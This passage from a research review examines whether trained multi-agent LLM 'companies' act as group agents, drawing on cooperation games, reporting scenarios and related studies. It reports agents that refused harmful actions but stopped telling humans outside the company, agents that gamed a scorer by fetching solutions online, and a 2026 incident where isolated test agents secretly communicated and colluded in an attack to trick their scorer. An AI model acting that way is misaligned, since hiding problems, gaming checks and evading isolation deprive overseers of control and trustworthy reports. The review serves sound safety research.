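Longer attempts could therefore account for nearly the whole rise. But reviewing did become more common by other measures. Companies spent about 2,900 tokens per hour on reviews, up from about 900, and the share of hires with titles such as "verifier" or "critic" doubled from 13% to 26%.

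The increase in helping is harder to explain this way. Early in training, a specialist planned or offered to help a colleague in 10% of attempts with at least two specialists. Near the end, the figure was close to 60%, but the same calculation predicts only 18%. In one late example, a specialist in a betting task found that the model it needed was missing from the shared files, asked the colleague building it about their progress, and offered to help.

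Reward sharing should produce such help if agents learn well, even if none of them thinks as a member of a group.

### Cooperation when each agent has its own payoff

If training on a collective reward taught the agents to choose actions based on what the group should do, they might continue to do so without the shared reward. Zarov and colleagues tested model checkpoints from between steps 50 and 200 of training in several games the model had not been trained on. These results come closest to separating a general habit of acting as a group from skill at earning a company's reward.

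In their *stag hunt*, eight agents each choose stag or hare. Hare always gives an agent four tokens of play money. Stag pays more, but only if at least six agents choose it. A single agent choosing for all eight would pick stag every time, as in Hi-Lo. Early in training, 98% of the agents' choices were stag, but by the end 56% were. Successful hunts fell from 2.97 out of three to 1.47.

The agents worried about relying on the others, and more of them mentioned the safety of the guaranteed payoff, but they did not talk more about self-interest. Such worry is partly self-fulfilling. An agent that chooses stag needs at least five of the other seven to join it. If each of them independently does so 98% of the time, this is almost certain, but at 56% the chance is only about a third. Hare may then be sensible even for a team reasoner who doubts that the others are reasoning as a team.

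The other games gave mixed results:

- In a public goods game, agents contributed 81% of their money at step 100, 31% at step 150 and about half at the end. When they could punish each other, they contributed 94% to 97% throughout.
- In a game between two teams, agents at step 50 spent 56% of their tokens against the other team. This fell to about 2%, then rose again to between 10% and 12%. They kept much of what they saved or gave it to their own team, and never put more than 1% into a pool that benefited all eight agents.
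- In a stranded crew of eight, two had to leave so that the air would last for the rest. Needless departures fell from 0.73 per run at step 50 to 0.20 at step 200. But at step 200, in 2 of the 30 runs, the crew drew lots, most of those drawn refused to go, and the air ran out.

In the second game, agents became less hostile to outsiders as they trained on a team reward, which slightly eases the worry that such rewards make agents hostile. But the agents did not extend their concern to the wider group. The stranded crew faces the same problem as the soldier and the grenade, except that a lottery decides who should go. Having that plan was not enough when nobody felt bound by it.

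Zarov and colleagues conclude that the agents became neither simply selfish nor simply collective-minded. They cooperated when others could enforce it or when it was advantageous within the game, and less when it depended on trust. This is some evidence against a general sense of "we", but the companies may still have had one during their own tasks, where the reward was shared.

### Refusing to do harm, but not reporting it

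Three further scenarios tested what the agents did when something was wrong. In each, they could do something harmful, refuse, or refuse and tell a human outside the group. There were 30 runs at each of ten points in training.

| What the agents could do | How many refused | Reported it, step 50 | Lowest point | Reported it, step 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take control away from a human committee | All | 100% of runs | 7% or less from step 100 | 7% or less |
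| Join other agents in a cyberattack | All | 77% of runs | 0% | 0% |
| Sign a doctored safety report | At least 99% | 68% of engineers | 36–38% | 53% |

Nearly all the agents refused throughout, but in the takeover and cyberattack scenarios they largely stopped telling anyone outside. They usually still recognised the problem. Even when reporting of the cyberattack had almost stopped, at least one agent considered alerting the humans in 97% to 100% of runs, although this fell to 70% by the last test. Reporting of the doctored safety report fell and then recovered, and the difference between steps 50 and 200 was not statistically significant.

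Zarov and colleagues call this *organisational insularity*. They hypothesise that agents learned to deal with everything inside the company because training never rewarded them for contacting anybody outside it. The researchers state that their experiments do not isolate the cause. The simplest version of this account does not easily explain the recovery in the third scenario, because they describe no reward for reporting that could have restored it.

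The decline may have little to do with groups. Any training that rewards only the task gives an agent no reason to write to a regulator. Zarov and colleagues also cite earlier work in which single agents reported wrongdoing less when their tasks were more complex or when they had other ways to respond. A useful comparison would be a single agent trained on the same tasks with the same amount of computing, then run through the same scenarios, but the researchers could not afford this. Groups that never trained together would also be a useful comparison. *Aligning AI Teams* (2026) examines how well an individual model's alignment carries over to a cooperative team of copies, using models that their developer had already trained.

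The distinction between refusing and reporting is useful in any case, because a designer who checked only whether these companies did harm would have seen almost no change over training, even as the humans responsible for them received fewer and fewer reports.

### Do the companies need a group-level explanation?

The test of Jørgensen and colleagues requires a company's behaviour to fit a model of the company as a single agent. A division of labour would fit such a model. So would reviewing, helping and hiring different specialists for different tasks, as these companies did. Risk roles became more common in business simulations, and verification roles became more common in software and research. But this behaviour also fits other explanations, and the experiment does not distinguish between them.

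The specialists are copies of one network, so one might anticipate another's next move simply because it would do the same. In a sense, training also treats the company as one agent, since it adjusts one set of weights to raise one number. If so, the company's behavior mainly reflects the designer's goal. One could replace a specialist with a different model of similar ability and see whether the company still divides its work just as well.

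The software set the agents up as a company, with a chief executive, tools for hiring and reporting, and a penalty for hiring too few people. Before this training, the agents had also learned from a great deal of human writing about companies. Zarov and colleagues acknowledge these influences and mention that a team of a hundred agents using Claude Opus 5.5, an Anthropic model, formed two tiers by itself with only messaging tools. A language-model team can therefore form a hierarchy without any training on that team's reward. A group that started without a chief executive would make a better test.

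Training may have produced better engineers who then happened to form better companies. A better engineer tests more and knows when a project needs one person in charge of the code. The missing single-agent run would help test this explanation too. If an agent trained alone hired leads and reviewers as soon as it became a chief executive, the collective reward would not be needed to explain those hires.

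It is also possible that the chief executive is the only agent we need to consider. It hires and fires, assigns roles and decides which tools each specialist has, so much of the company's behaviour could reflect the chief executive's plan. That plan explains the hiring better than it explains the help specialists offer each other on their own initiative.

The closest thing to a causal test was accidental. Some companies and single agents found ways to score highly without solving the problem, and the researchers kept blocking these methods. In one set of programming tasks, the correct solution was still in the project's stored history. After the researchers removed it, 24 of 66 attempts fetched the solution or the project's code from the internet instead. Those attempts scored 0.58 on average, compared with 0.05 for the rest. This is evidence of goal-directed behaviour, because a fixed habit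 of looking in the history would have stopped working, while a system pursuing the score would look for another route. But a single agent with internet access could do all of this, so it doesn't show that the goal belongs to the group.

A deliberate experiment could follow the test proposed for the Cleanup team and train new companies from scratch, rewarding some for speed and others for correctness. The alternatives to the explanation that a company acts as a single planner would be that a chief executive uses passive helpers, or that specialists each pursue their own part.

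### Other groups of language models

In most other recent work on training such teams, agents do not learn from one undivided score. *From Delegation to Coordination* (2026) also uses one network for the main agent and its assistants, but it adjusts the team's signal for each assistant so that the team's failure never discourages what a helpful assistant did, and its success never reinforces what a harmful one did. This removes some of the unfairness in the example of the idle specialist. *MultiAgent-OPD* (2026) trains a leader and an answering agent on the final result, while the agent that searches for information gets separate guidance on its steps.

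*Training LLMs for Multi-Agent Collaboration with Verifiable Information Rewards* (2026) goes further and rewards individual parts of a message. One model plays every member of a team, and training rewards it for useful statements, useful questions and good private answers. This may well be a better way to teach communication, but it makes the communication weaker evidence that the group is acting as an agent. An agent rewarded directly for sharing what it knows has a reason to share it even if it never considers what the team is trying to do.

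Sometimes the trained part of a system is a single agent. The *Sakana Fugu Technical Report* (2026) describes a coordinator trained by reinforcement learning to write instructions for other powerful models. The coordinator learns to use their different strengths and to choose when they should work independently or together. Although the system looks like a team, it is most naturally described as one agent using others as tools.

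*Training Small LLMs as Spatial Multi-Agent Policies* (2026) shows more directly that success does not imply teamwork. The experimenters trained small language models with the same method in three games. In two of them, the agents earned a high reward, but they divided the work in only one. In the other, one agent worked while its partner did nothing. In the third game, the reward barely rose, although the agents had switched to harvesting sustainably. How far the agents cooperated depended on the game's incentives, and the reward curve alone would have been misleading in two of the three games.

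The agents in that study shared a base network, but each also had a small set of its own weights. When they shared those too, they behaved almost identically. The specialists in Avalon-M1 behave differently despite having no weights of their own, perhaps because the chief executive gives each one a written role. If so, their differences come more from their instructions than from anything the group learned about dividing its work.

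### Hundreds of agents and one target

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on security tasks attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Many had the same problem, a task that they could not solve honestly. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, reports in a summary that their most common reason for joining was to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it. Agents with similar tasks and a way to share what they found could converge on this approach without any goal that belonged only to the group. It is harder to explain why some agents risked failing their own tasks to get information for the others,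 but METR found that agents were generally inclined to help their "peers", and that recruiters often looked for agents with little budget left, which had less to lose. The agents also coordinated imperfectly and sometimes came into conflict. Overlapping individual goals and a willingness to help seem enough to explain what happened. A group-level goal remains possible, but to show one, an experimenter would have to change the agents' circumstances and find that they kept pursuing it when it no longer served their own tasks.
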